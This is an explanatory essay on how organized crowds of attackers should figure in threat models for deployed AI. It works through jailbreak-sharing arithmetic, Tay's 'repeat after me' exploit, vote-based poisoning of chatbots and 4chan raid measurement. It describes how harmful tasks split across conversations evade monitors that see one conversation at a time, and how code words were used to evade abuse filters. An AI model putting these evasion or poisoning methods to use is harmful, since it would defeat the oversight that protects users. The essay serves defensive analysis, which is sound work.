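# Organized crowds of attackers in threat models for deployed AI

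## What separates an organized crowd from many independent bad users

A threat model describes who may attack a system, what they want, what they know, what resources and access they have, and how much of their activity the defender can see. Security engineers write one before choosing defenses, because a defense that stops an amateur may do nothing against an intelligence service. Developers and researchers now also write them for deployed AI, meaning the chatbots, image generators and paid programming interfaces (APIs) that the public can use.

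Many of these threat models describe one bad user with one account, but real attackers often trade prompts on forums, split up the work, and pick up where others got stuck. An organized crowd is a set of people or accounts that share methods, divide labor or improve attacks together, whether or not anyone directs them. An independent bad user learns only from their own attempts. Forty people passing prompts around a chat room are an organized crowd, while five thousand strangers who never communicate are independent bad users, because the distinction depends on cooperation rather than numbers.

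### What goes into a threat model

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, defines a threat model by the attackers, their capabilities and their objective. A threat model for an AI system should cover more. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, want researchers to specify what behavior the attackers want and why, whether they can inspect the model's internals or only read its answers, whether they can query it repeatedly, and how many malicious users there are.

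The parts of a threat model that matter most when comparing crowds with individuals include the attacker's goal, knowledge, query budget and identities. The goal is what the attacker wants from the system, such as one dangerous recipe or ten thousand scam messages. Knowledge covers both the harmful subject and the system's defenses. The query budget is the number of requests the attacker can make. Identities are the accounts, payment cards and network addresses those requests come from.

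The remaining part is what the defender sees, which can change the outcome even when the attacker does the same things. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a defender who sees only the current prompt from one who sees the full history of the exchange. An innocent-looking question may be harmless after one history but supply the last missing piece of something dangerous after another, and a defender who sees only the current prompt has to treat both cases alike.

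Written threat models are usually short. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), a study of automated jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block), assumes a single attacker who knows the harmful request and the general techniques but cannot see inside the model. The attacker may use a second AI model to refine prompts and must succeed within a single budget of B queries. This setup is reasonable for testing one technique but is of little use for assessing threats to a public service.

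More elaborate versions can leave the same gap. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) study attackers who collect a model's outputs to train another model. They argue that nobody can say whether a defense works without first specifying the attacker, which they do with three things: the total number of queries, the number of distinct prompts available, and a description of what the API lets a user send and receive. They treat rate limits and monitoring for coordinated activity as ways to limit the number of queries. An attack of a hundred thousand queries is therefore described the same way whether it comes from one account or 5,000, though the two would look nothing alike to the company receiving them.

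*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) probably has the most careful single-user threat model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some level. The attacker in this one is a novice "lone wolf" with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Clymer and colleagues estimate the number of such attempts per year, each attempt's chance of success and the damage a success would do, and they treat the attempts as independent. They admit that some of their assumptions are false, but hold that a developer can set all of them conservatively.

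They also recognized that attackers may not act independently. Once a model is public, they write, a much larger pool of people can look for jailbreaks and share them, including people with no harmful plans of their own. So they let their testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, and they simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example numbers, risk took three months to cross the acceptable threshold. But the simulation represents sharing only as a date on which the safeguards stop working. It holds the rate and spacing of attempts fixed, so it doesn't account for new attackers drawn in by the jailbreak, and it assumes attackers have no contact with one another.

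Organized crowds are hard to place on a scale of attacker skill. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends assumptions that range from novices to advanced persistent threat groups, the well-resourced teams that break into networks and stay there. In a crowd of several thousand novices who share a chat room, no member has a professional team's skill, but together they can make far more attempts than most professionals would bother with. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* says developers should state which threat actors they considered and what they assumed. One such assumption, which is easy to make without noticing, is that attackers don't talk to each other.

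### Accounts, safeguards, rate limits and monitors

Providers usually apply bans and limits to accounts, the identities under which they record users' requests. An account is an imperfect stand-in for a person, because one party can run many accounts that pose as separate users (Sybil accounts), and several people can share one login. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges that its defense assumes the provider can tie activity to something stable such as an account, and that a determined attacker might rotate through several.

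Safeguards are measures that prevent users from getting harmful outputs. The AI Security Institute distinguishes system safeguards, which stop someone with access from eliciting harmful behavior from the model, from access safeguards, which stop that person from getting access at all, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other safeguards effective over time. Rescorla explains that the two main techniques inside the system are training the model to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs. The filters are often classifiers, separate AI models that score a request or a response and block it if the score is too high.

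Some jailbreaks are more worth sharing than others. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain, so people who receive it can use it for their own questions, not just the finder's. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, named "highly effective universal jailbreaks" as the most concerning technique in a report on its safeguards.

A rate limit caps how many requests an account, payment method or network address may make in a given time. It constrains an individual directly, but a crowd's total allowance grows in proportion to its size because each new member adds their own.

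A monitor scores activity for signs of misuse. The standard kind looks at one conversation at a time, while a stateful monitor stores earlier requests and can score them together, even across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a stateful monitor that groups similar conversations from different users and sends a group to a language model for review once enough suspicion has built up. Two measures of error matter for any monitor. The false positive rate is the share of innocent users or requests it flags, and precision is the share of flagged users or requests that are hostile.

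### What coordination adds

Coordination gives attackers three things that a larger number of separate attackers would not have.

Members of an organized crowd can share methods. Once one person has done the work of finding an attack that succeeds, the others can copy it with almost no effort.

Members of an organized crowd can divide labor. One writes prompts, another obtains accounts, and a third spreads the results, so only one member needs each skill. They can also split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Brown and colleagues point out that a monitor limited to one conversation inherently cannot detect this, because the harmful purpose appears only when someone combines the pieces.

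Members of an organized crowd can also build on each other's results. An attacker who knows what almost worked yesterday, and what forty people have already tried without success, has a better starting point than one working alone, who will repeat attempts that have already failed for others.

None of this requires a leader or a plan, but it can leave traces. Brown and colleagues had six testers attack their monitor for two months, using more than a thousand user IDs. The testers reused variants of the same attack across accounts, which helped the monitor catch even ordinary jailbreaks. A method that spreads through a crowd plausibly leaves a similar trail, visible to a defender who can look across accounts.

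### A worked example

Suppose 5,000 attackers each try 20 times to get past a model's safeguards, and each try has a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing a reusable method.

The 1 in 100,000 figure is a round number close to the rates reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Invited testers attacked several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, using eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions that were at least half as good as an unprotected model's. Testers found 5 such vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against one version and 2 in 226,000 against another, both roughly 1 in 114,000. They found 1 in about 198,000 queries against the version built for production.

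The 5,000 attackers make 100,000 tries between them. If they work alone, the expected number of finds is 100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1, so on average about one attacker ends up with a working method. The chance that nobody finds one is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one find is about 63%.

If the first attacker to find a method posts it for the others, the chance that somebody finds one is still 63%, because nobody has made extra or better attempts. But when somebody does find one, all 5,000 have it, so the expected number of attackers who succeed is 0.632 × 5,000, or about 3,160.

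Iteration changes the other number. Suppose that learning from each other doubles the chance per try, to 1 in 50,000, or raises it tenfold, to 1 in 10,000. (Both multipliers are illustrations.)

| How the 5,000 attackers work | Chance of at least one find | Expected attackers with a working method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 63% | about 1 |
| First find shared | 63% | about 3,160 |
| Shared, chance per try doubled | 86% | about 4,320 |
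| Shared, chance per try up tenfold | over 99.9% | nearly 5,000 |

Whether the jump from 1 to 3,160 matters depends on the type of harm. Harm from fraud, harassment and abusive images grows with the number of people who can cause it, so for these sharing is most of the problem. If a single success would be catastrophic, the more important figure is the 63% chance that at least one attacker succeeds. Sharing alone doesn't change that chance, but iteration raises it. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction for defenders. They say that blocking each harmful response is critical where even one could do outsized damage, while finding and banning the worst users may be enough where harm is spread over many requests.

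Sharing can still matter a great deal where one success is enough, provided the people who find methods are mostly not the people who would do the damage. This follows from the point Clymer and colleagues make about people who look for jailbreaks without meaning any harm. Suppose only 50 of the 5,000 would ever use a method for something terrible and the rest are hobbyists. Working alone, those 50 make 1,000 tries and have about a 1% chance of finding a method. If the hobbyists post what they find, the chance that the dangerous 50 get one rises to 63%.

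The arithmetic assumes that each try is independent and equally likely to work, that a method that works for its finder works for everyone, and that the developer doesn't patch it before the others have used it. The second assumption matters least. If the method worked for only one in ten of the people who received it, the expected number of successes would still be a little over 300. Fast patching could reduce that number much further.

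The assumption that tries are equal and independent is harder to defend, and it probably makes the example overstate what isolated users would find. The one method found against Anthropic's production version took 30 hours of work. Testers averaged about 114 attempts an hour on that system, so 30 hours is about 3,400 attempts, while 20 tries take about ten minutes. If a working method usually takes a long run of attempts that build on one another, 5,000 people who each stop after ten minutes and tell nobody may well find nothing. If the same people passed along their unfinished work, they could put in those 30 hours in 180 ten-minute sessions.

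## Tay, 2016: a crowd against a chatbot that repeated and learned

Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that imitated the way Americans aged 18 to 24 talk online. It launched on March 23, 2016, on Twitter and the messaging apps GroupMe and Kik (Fortune, 2016). Microsoft built it from public data and material from a staff that included improvisational comedians, and told users that Tay would get smarter the more they chatted with it. About 16 hours after the launch, the company took Tay offline because it was posting racist abuse and praise for Hitler.

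Tay has little in common technically with today's chatbots, but the case is still useful because the crowd had two possible ways to control what Tay posted. Tay repeated text on command, and Microsoft had designed it to learn from its users. The size of a crowd matters much more when attackers exploit learning than when they use the repeat command.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay's first tweet went out at 8:14 am, according to the *Tay AI* entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture. For some hours it traded banter and lame jokes with a growing number of followers. Around 2 pm Eastern time, someone posted about it on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan. The board's users had a reputation for raids, which are bursts of hostile activity on one site by people who gathered on another. The thread drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots of exchanges with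 Tay.

At first the /pol/ users tried things more or less at random, with little effect. Then, shortly before 8 pm Eastern, a Twitter user discovered by chance that if somebody wrote "repeat after me" to Tay, it would post whatever text they gave it. About five minutes later, instructions appeared on /pol/ with an example showing that the trick worked.

Around midnight Tay posted that it needed sleep, and the account stopped tweeting. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) put Tay's total at more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute. It's unclear how many were offensive, and IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) gives only "a troubling percentage." Microsoft switched the account back on by mistake on March 30, and Tay sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, many telling users they were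 too fast and should take a rest.

### What Microsoft had tested

In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, described how the company had prepared Tay for release. It had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay under various conditions, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience." It also had a reassuring precedent in its earlier chatbot XiaoIce, which some 40 million people in China were using. Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack."

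Lee didn't say what the oversight was, as The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out. If it was the repeat function, a single hostile tester could have found it, because using it took no skill. User studies can easily miss such a flaw when the participants came for a pleasant chat. The game developer Zoë Quinn, whom Tay had insulted at another user's prompting, wrote that designers should be asking "how could this be used to hurt someone."

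### Coordination or imitation

Microsoft's account of the cause shifted over two days. In one statement on March 24, the company said only that some of Tay's replies reflected the kinds of interactions people were having with it. The same day, a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users," according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On March 25, Lee called it "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft had an obvious reason to prefer this last version, since an attack makes the company seem less at fault than a badly designed feature does. Lee offered no account numbers, logs or timing data to support it.

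The forum threads are better evidence. According to IEEE Spectrum, the 4chan post linked to Tay's account and urged users to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. People also published instructions five minutes after the discovery, which shows that they were deliberately passing on a method.

Tay replied in public, so anyone reading its tweets could see both the command and the result, and could copy the command without having heard of /pol/. The reporting shows no sign of a leader, a schedule or assigned roles. No one established how many of the abusive tweets came from people who had read the threads, and 315 replies is a small number compared with 96,000 tweets.

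Some people on /pol/ probably organized loosely, and many others probably imitated what they saw. The /pol/ users count as an organized crowd because they shared methods, and the imitators weren't independent bad users because they learned from other attackers. "Coordinated attack" is misleading only if it suggests a planned operation with divided labor. The distinction between the two groups matters for choosing a defense, because banning everyone who posted in the threads would have left the imitators free to continue, while removing the repeat function would have stopped both groups from using it.

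### What Tay repeated and what it learned

The Verge searched through Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. In *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, Walker (2016) blamed part of the problem on "a poorly conceived piece of programming." These tweets embarrassed Microsoft and hurt their targets, but they aren't evidence that Tay learned, because users supplied every word.

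Tay composed other offensive tweets itself instead of copying them. The best-known came during an ordinary conversation, when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." IEEE Spectrum treats this as proof that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language and was producing it unprompted.

Tay's sentence about Hitler and atheism is weak evidence that it learned from the trolls. Microsoft had built Tay from public data, which very likely mentioned both subjects, and a program that recombines phrases could have produced the same sentence before the trolling began. Showing that Tay learned would require comparing its answers to the same questions before and after the trolling, and no such comparison seems to exist. Tay's tweets were also inconsistent. Within 15 hours it called feminism a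 "cancer" and also tweeted "i love feminism now."

Microsoft may have made some of the changes itself. Users spent a long time trying to get Tay to support Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, and at one point it seemed to agree. Later it answered questions on the subject with nearly identical condemnations, which The Washington Post took as a sign that staff had stepped in.

Many of Tay's worst tweets came from its repeat function, and how much Tay learned from the crowd is unknown. One person could use the repeat function alone, so a crowd mainly made it more likely that someone would discover it and increased the number of people using it. By contrast, attackers who want to change what a system learns usually need to supply enough data to outweigh what other users supply.

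### How large a group has to be

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how much control a group gets over a model by changing its own share of the training data. They had gig workers in mind, but the same mathematics applies to trolls because it doesn't depend on the group's goal.

Suppose a platform trains a classifier, a model that assigns a label to each input. A group supplies a fraction α of the training data. Its members all add the same signal to their inputs, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and attach the label they want the model to learn. The signal also turns up by chance in a fraction ξ of everyone else's data. The group's success, S(α), is the probability that the trained classifier gives the chosen label to a random input once someone adds the signal to it. For an ideal classifier, which always picks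 the most common label for each input, the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) states the result as

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ

The group can lose on an input only if ordinary examples of that input are at least as common in the training data as the group's own. The fraction of inputs on which it loses therefore can't exceed the share of the data that is ordinary and carries the signal, (1 − α)ξ, divided by the group's share, α.

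With 1% of the data and a signal found in 0.1% of ordinary examples, the group is sure of at least 1 − 99 × 0.001 = 90.1% success. Other combinations give:

| Group's share of the data | Signal in 0.01% of ordinary data | Signal in 0.1% | Signal in 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99.0% | 90.1% | 50.5% |
| 0.5% | 98.0% | 80.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 90.0% | 0.1% | no guarantee |

These are guaranteed minimums, so a low number doesn't mean that the group fails.

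The formula is easier to interpret with counts instead of fractions. The size of the platform then cancels out, and the guarantee becomes 1 minus the ratio of ordinary examples carrying the signal to examples from the group. In the 90.1% case, a platform with a million examples has 10,000 from the group and 990 ordinary ones that carry the signal. Adding ten million ordinary examples wouldn't weaken the guarantee unless some of them carried the signal too.

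The same formula suggests that obscure subjects are the most exposed. Trolls who want to change a model's answers to other people's questions can't rely on those people to type a strange character, so the question itself has to serve as the signal. The group then has to outweigh the ordinary data on that question, and there may be almost none if the question is obscure.

The bound above assumes an ideal classifier. Hardt and colleagues' full bound also accounts for a model's imperfections, and they corrected that part in August 2024. Their experiments show that small groups can succeed against real models too. They trained a language model on 25,000 freelancers' résumés to predict each person's skills. When the group added a rare dash every 20 words and changed the skill labels, it consistently controlled the predictions with fewer than 125 altered résumés, under 0.5% of the data. When it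 could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, and even then it couldn't reliably make that skill the model's top prediction.

These results assume that everyone follows the instructions. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with members who used the wrong character or put it in the wrong place. In some conditions success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data did better when 10% of its members made mistakes than a group twice its size did when 40% made mistakes. An instruction as simple as "repeat after me" leaves little room for such errors, which may be part of why the trick spread so well.

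Groups can also get in each other's way. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group's success dropped from near 100% to nearly 25% when a second group acted on the same system. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derive bounds that a group can calculate knowing only part of what the others are doing. Real crowds are often fragmented, so a defender who adds up all the hostile users may overestimate what they can do together.

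Members of a large group can pool their data to work out which changes will have the most effect. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) found in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* that a group's absolute size matters for this reason, as well as its share of users. They conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable, since the same percentage of users is a bigger group.

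### Corrupting a model with votes

Modern chatbots don't usually learn from each conversation as it happens, but many developers periodically retrain them on users' up-votes and down-votes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that an attacker who controls only prompts and votes can plant false claims and bad habits in a model, even though voters can only judge text the model produced and can't write training data themselves.

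The attacker writes prompts that make the model sometimes give a normal answer and sometimes a false one, then votes for the false one. Retraining makes the model more likely to give the false answer, even to people who ask the question normally. Hillel and colleagues simulated the votes and retrained an open model with 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. In the basic setup, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were hostile and the rest were ordinary feedback.

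One test used two-option questions about a made-up animal. The model chose the false claim that the animal was real 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% when the hostile prompts also contained the question the attacker was targeting. In a test with fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Even when 100 hostile examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model picked the fake news 73% of the time.

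Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of hostile examples matters more than their share. Ordinary votes on recipes and homework don't contradict a false claim about the stock market. The conclusion fits the counting version of Hardt and colleagues' formula, although that formula is about classifiers.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In the animal and news tests, the model returned to its original answers at the usual numbers of hostile examples. In one preliminary run, 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000 produced the false content in only 16% of answers. The exception was insecure code. With the basic 200 hostile examples, the model wrote the insecure pattern in 60% of its solutions, perhaps because the attack only had to make it favor a pattern it could already write. A second training method had smaller effects, 11% on two-option questions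 and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call these comparable to the first method's, which seems to overstate them. They couldn't test the safeguards that commercial providers may use.

Even so, a company that trains on votes shouldn't count on honest users to outweigh hostile ones, or on a general test to reveal the damage, since the attacked models' scores on a standard knowledge benchmark barely moved. Capping the number of votes that count from each account would help against the lone attacker Hillel and colleagues considered but, like any per-account limit, would do much less against a crowd. To stop a crowd, the company would have to notice that many accounts were praising the same odd claim, or throw out votes on answers whose wording came from the prompt. Retraining in batches at least gives it time to look, which Microsoft didn't have with Tay.

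Another option is differentially private training, which caps each example's effect on the model and adds random noise. In experiments on classifiers, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) found in *Crowding Out the Noise* that this training made it harder for a group to steer the model. Stronger privacy settings also make the model less useful, and a large enough group can still steer it.

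## Raids on YouTube from 4chan: how coordination was measured

Reporters never established how many of the people abusing Tay came from /pol/. A few months later, Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues began collecting the board's posts and comparing them with comments on YouTube, the site its users linked to most. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) covers more than 8 million posts gathered over two and a half months. Its measure of coordination requires little more than two lists of timestamps, and later researchers built on it. The measure gives good evidence that /pol/ users raided YouTube, but it can't establish whether they raided any particular video.

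### How a raid unfolds

A raid on YouTube typically starts when someone on /pol/ posts a link to a video, sometimes with the words "you know what to do." Regulars understand the hint, and it's safer than an order because 4chan can ban users who explicitly call for raids. Some of them leave hateful comments on the video, then return to the thread to brag, post screenshots of the target's reaction, or share spare accounts. Latecomers can read the thread to see what the others have done.

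Many calls for a raid seem to fail. Ling, Balcı and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at Zoombombing*, studied 123 threads on 4chan and 95 tweets that asked strangers to disrupt online meetings. The invitation opened 100 of the threads, and 46 of those got no reply, though somebody may have joined the meeting without replying. In 20 threads users openly refused, some with the stock phrase "not your personal army." So a threat model that counts everyone on a hostile forum as an attacker will overestimate the size of the attack.

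Defenders had very little time to respond when a call to attack worked. In 115 of the 123 threads, the meeting was already under way when the invitation appeared. Judging by the 37 threads in which participants reported back, attacks were over within 20 minutes.

### Measuring the lag

Hine and colleagues looked for raids by comparing the timing of comments on 19,568 YouTube videos with the timing of posts in the 10,809 4chan threads that linked to them. They reasoned that if people were coming to a video from a thread, commenting on the video should rise and fall in step with posting in the thread. They couldn't find raids by searching for calls to action, because raiders hint at a raid rather than call for one openly.

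Some threads last minutes and others last many hours, so the first step was to put them all on one scale. Time 0 is the moment somebody posted the link, and time 1 is the last post in the thread:

rescaled time = (t − t_link) / (t_last − t_link)

If a thread ran for 60 minutes after the link was posted, a YouTube comment made 15 minutes after the link is at 0.25 on the time scale. Hine and colleagues kept the comments between −10 and +10, which were 35% of all comments on these videos.

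The researchers then smoothed each video's comments into a curve and found its peak. For 14% of the videos, the peak fell between 0 and 1, meaning the thread was still active.

The thread's life takes up one twentieth of the window from −10 to +10, so about 5% of peaks would fall inside it by chance. The observed 14% is higher, but peaks don't fall at random. People link to videos that are new or in the news, which is also when everyone else comments on them. A campaign advertisement released that morning could easily peak during a /pol/ thread about it even if nobody from /pol/ left a comment. Hine and colleagues also note that this result isn't necessarily evidence of raids.

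A better test would compare the comments with those that would have appeared without the link. *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (2018) did something like this for Reddit, where one community often links to a post in another. It modeled ordinary user activity and used the model to identify links that had led a significant number of people to comment.

Hine and colleagues used cross-correlation to estimate the delay between 4chan posts and YouTube comments. This method shifts one series of events in time until it best matches the other. For lists of timestamps, that involves subtracting every post time from every comment time and finding the most common difference.

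Suppose someone posts a link on /pol/ at 8:00, and the thread gets three more posts, at 8:02, 8:05 and 8:10. The video gets comments at 8:03, 8:06, 8:11 and 8:30. (These times are invented.) The differences in minutes are:

| YouTube comment | Minus the 8:02 post | Minus the 8:05 post | Minus the 8:10 post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8:03 | 1 | −2 | −7 |
| 8:06 | 4 | 1 | −4 |
| 8:11 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
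| 8:30 | 28 | 25 | 20 |

A difference of 1 minute occurs three times and every other difference only once, so the estimated lag is 1 minute. The thread lasted 10 minutes after the link was posted, so the lag is 0.1 on the rescaled clock. The 8:30 comment is unrelated to the thread and doesn't affect the estimate. Real timestamps rarely give exactly equal differences, so Hine and colleagues smoothed the differences before looking for the peak. Differences of 55 and 65 seconds then count toward the same lag.

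This procedure always produces a lag, even for two unrelated streams, because some time difference has to be the most common. With few posts, a lag near zero can easily occur by chance, and the median /pol/ thread had only 7 posts. Two groups reacting to the same live event would also post at similar times, even if neither had sent the other.

### Hateful comments and shared accounts

To tell raids from ordinary interest, Hine and colleagues counted the comments that contained at least one word from a dictionary of more than 1,000 hateful terms. Videos with a lag closer to zero tended to have a higher rate of hateful comments.

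The researchers also compared the hateful share of comments during the thread with the share in an equally long period just before it. Videos where the share was higher during the thread were significantly more synchronized with /pol/ than other videos (p < 0.01). This is more convincing than the first result, because some videos attract hateful comments whether or not anyone links to them. A word list is still a crude measure, because it counts sarcasm and quotation as hate and misses coded insults.

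The study then checked whether the same accounts commented on multiple videos. For each pair of videos, it calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of accounts that commented on both videos divided by the number that commented on either. If two videos have 100 commenters each and share 20, the index is 20/180, or about 11%. Videos with a relatively high overlap with at least one other video also tended to have a lag near zero between the /pol/ thread and the YouTube comments, as we would expect if raiders reused their accounts. Fans of a political channel also comment on many of its videos, but it's harder to explain why their timing would follow a /pol/ thread.

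The three patterns strongly suggest that /pol/ was raiding YouTube. Hine and colleagues go further at one point, concluding that almost all the videos that received hateful comments during a thread were probably connected to raids. That seems too strong, since a trend across thousands of videos doesn't establish the cause in each one, and a fight already going on in the comments may have prompted somebody to post the link. They are more careful in the paper's conclusion, where they write that they "do not claim an ability to *classify*" raids.

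A similar pattern appears on news sites. Zannettou, ElSherief and colleagues (2020) analyzed 125 million comments on 412,000 news articles in *Measuring and Characterizing Hate Speech on News Websites*. When someone posted an article on /pol/ or one of six Reddit communities, it tended to get more comments, including more hateful ones. Here too, the same news could have prompted both the post and the comments.

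### Operation Google

On September 22, 2016, a /pol/ user started a thread proposing a much broader raid. Google had just announced a machine learning tool for detecting abuse, and Twitter had similar plans. The proposal was for people to replace racial slurs with the names of technology companies and products, such as "Google" and "Skype," and to spread certain hashtags. The aim was to poison the new tools by corrupting what they learned from people's posts.

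Hardt and colleagues' formula implies that common words are a bad choice for poisoning, because millions of people write "Google" for ordinary reasons. Such words work well for attackers who only want to evade a filter, because no site can block them.

That day "google" appeared on /pol/ at more than 5 times its normal rate and "Skype" at almost twice its normal rate, but the burst was over by September 26. The board's users didn't cut back on the slurs that these code words were supposed to replace.

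The campaign drew little activity on Twitter. In a 1% sample of public tweets, Hine and colleagues found the most popular of the hashtags in 5 of about 3 million tweets on the busiest day, which suggests roughly 500 across Twitter. They remark that this was somewhat at odds with the amount of press coverage.

But the hashtags were only part of the plan. For *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017) collected more than a million tweets that contained the code words themselves. Hateful uses peaked around October 4, almost two weeks after the call and well after the burst on /pol/ had ended. Operation Google was therefore probably bigger than one would estimate from the hashtags alone. It's unclear how much bigger, because Magu and colleagues labeled tweets until they had roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless ones, so we can't use their sample to estimate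 how common the hateful ones were.

A classifier trained to tell the two kinds of tweets apart was right 79% of the time. It flagged 236 of the 951 harmless tweets, a false positive rate of about 25%. On a site where nearly everyone who writes "Skype" means the video-calling program, most of the tweets it flagged would be harmless.

### Predicting the targets

In *You Know What to Do*, Mariconti, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues (2018) tried to predict which videos would be raided. Their system scored each video using only what YouTube has at upload, which includes metadata such as the title, tags and description, the thumbnail, and a transcript of the audio. For the riskiest videos, YouTube could then hold comments for approval, slow commenting, or warn the uploader.

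They trained the system on examples of raids from Hine and colleagues' data. A video counted as raided if its lag was under a day and it received more than 0.0001 hateful comments per second, which gave them 428 videos. They call these thresholds conservative, but 0.0001 per second is about one hateful comment every three hours, and a day is much longer than most threads last. They also looked through the videos by hand. For comparison, they used 789 videos that were linked on /pol/ but had no hateful comments and a lag of more than a day, along with 14,444 videos from YouTube at large.

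The main result was an AUC (area under the curve) of 94%. This is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen raided video a higher score than a randomly chosen one that wasn't raided. An AUC of 50% is no better than a coin flip, and 100% is perfect.

Precision was only 3% to 4%, despite an AUC of 94%. The test set had 85 raided videos among almost 15,000 others. The version that caught the most raids found 88% of them, or about 75, but it flagged about 16% of all the videos, or roughly 2,400. That is 32 flags for every raid it caught. Precision would be even lower on YouTube itself, where raids are presumably much rarer than 85 in 15,000.

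The system reached an AUC of 96% when distinguishing videos linked on /pol/ from the rest of YouTube, but only 80% when picking out the raided videos from among those linked on /pol/. Much of the 94% therefore probably reflects the kind of video that interests /pol/ (words like "police" were typical of the raided ones) rather than whether anyone went on to attack it.

The system learned to predict which videos had hateful comments and a short lag. It received neither as input, so it wasn't simply repeating its labels, but if some of those videos weren't raided, a high AUC wouldn't reveal the mistake. Mariconti and colleagues also left out borderline videos, which makes the test easier than real use would be. All the raids came from one board during one summer, in the middle of a US presidential campaign.

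### Tracing a raid to its forum

In *TUBERAIDER*, Saeed, Papadamou and colleagues (2023) tried to identify which community was behind a raid. They studied 4chan's /pol/ board, the pro-Trump Reddit forum r/The_Donald, and 16 Reddit forums about incels, men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Their system first looks for a peak in a video's comments, then compares the words in those comments with each community's 20 most distinctive words.

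The classifier named the right source for 75.3% of 200 videos, 50 of which had no connection to any of the three communities. Random guessing among the four possible answers would be right about 25% of the time. The classifier was least accurate for /pol/, where it got 4 of 10 videos wrong in one breakdown of the results.

However, the "right source" meant the community where somebody had linked the video, whether or not a raid followed. People on these forums share many videos because they like them. The system reasonably labeled one of these, Earth, Wind & Fire's "Let's Groove," as unrelated, but this counted as an error. The 75.3% therefore measures how well the system recognizes a community's language, and only indirectly how well it recognizes raids.

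Looking for peaks in comments also ruled out few videos. Saeed and colleagues defined a peak as any day with more comments than the video's daily average plus one standard deviation. By that definition, 19,763 of 20,325 videos had at least one peak, and the average was 17.5 per video. The researchers therefore ignored peaks of fewer than 90 comments. To check what this threshold might miss, two people read the comments on 99 videos below it. One found two possible attacks and the other found one, which suggests that raids on the less popular videos these forums link to are rare.

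Saeed and colleagues ran the system on 9,999 linked videos, and 8,644 fell below the threshold. The system traced 700 of the remaining 1,355 to the community that had linked them, and the researchers treated these as likely raids. Comments on the 700 had an average toxicity score of 0.246 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.218 for the videos it couldn't trace and 0.147 for ordinary videos. The difference between the first two scores is statistically significant but small, and both are much further from the score for ordinary videos.

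One of the paper's three case studies also looks doubtful. It starts with a Reddit post about an old television musical number, whose author is plainly making fun of incels. The quoted YouTube comments from around the same time are sexist, but it's hard to see why that post would have led anyone to write them.

### When the crowd is a script

More recent raids don't always involve many people. In 2021 attackers flooded chatrooms on the livestreaming site Twitch with racist messages. For *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023), Han, Seering and colleagues recorded the chat on 9,664 popular channels for two weeks in September 2021. They started with messages from accounts that Twitch users had listed as suspected bots, searched for near-identical messages from other accounts, and repeated the search until they found nothing new.

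Han and colleagues found 60 raids on 57 channels. The median raid used 32 accounts, and most raids lasted less than 16 seconds. Almost all the account names were random strings of letters and numbers. The researchers think that a single party probably created and controlled many of these accounts, so what looked to a streamer like 32 attackers may have been one person running a script.

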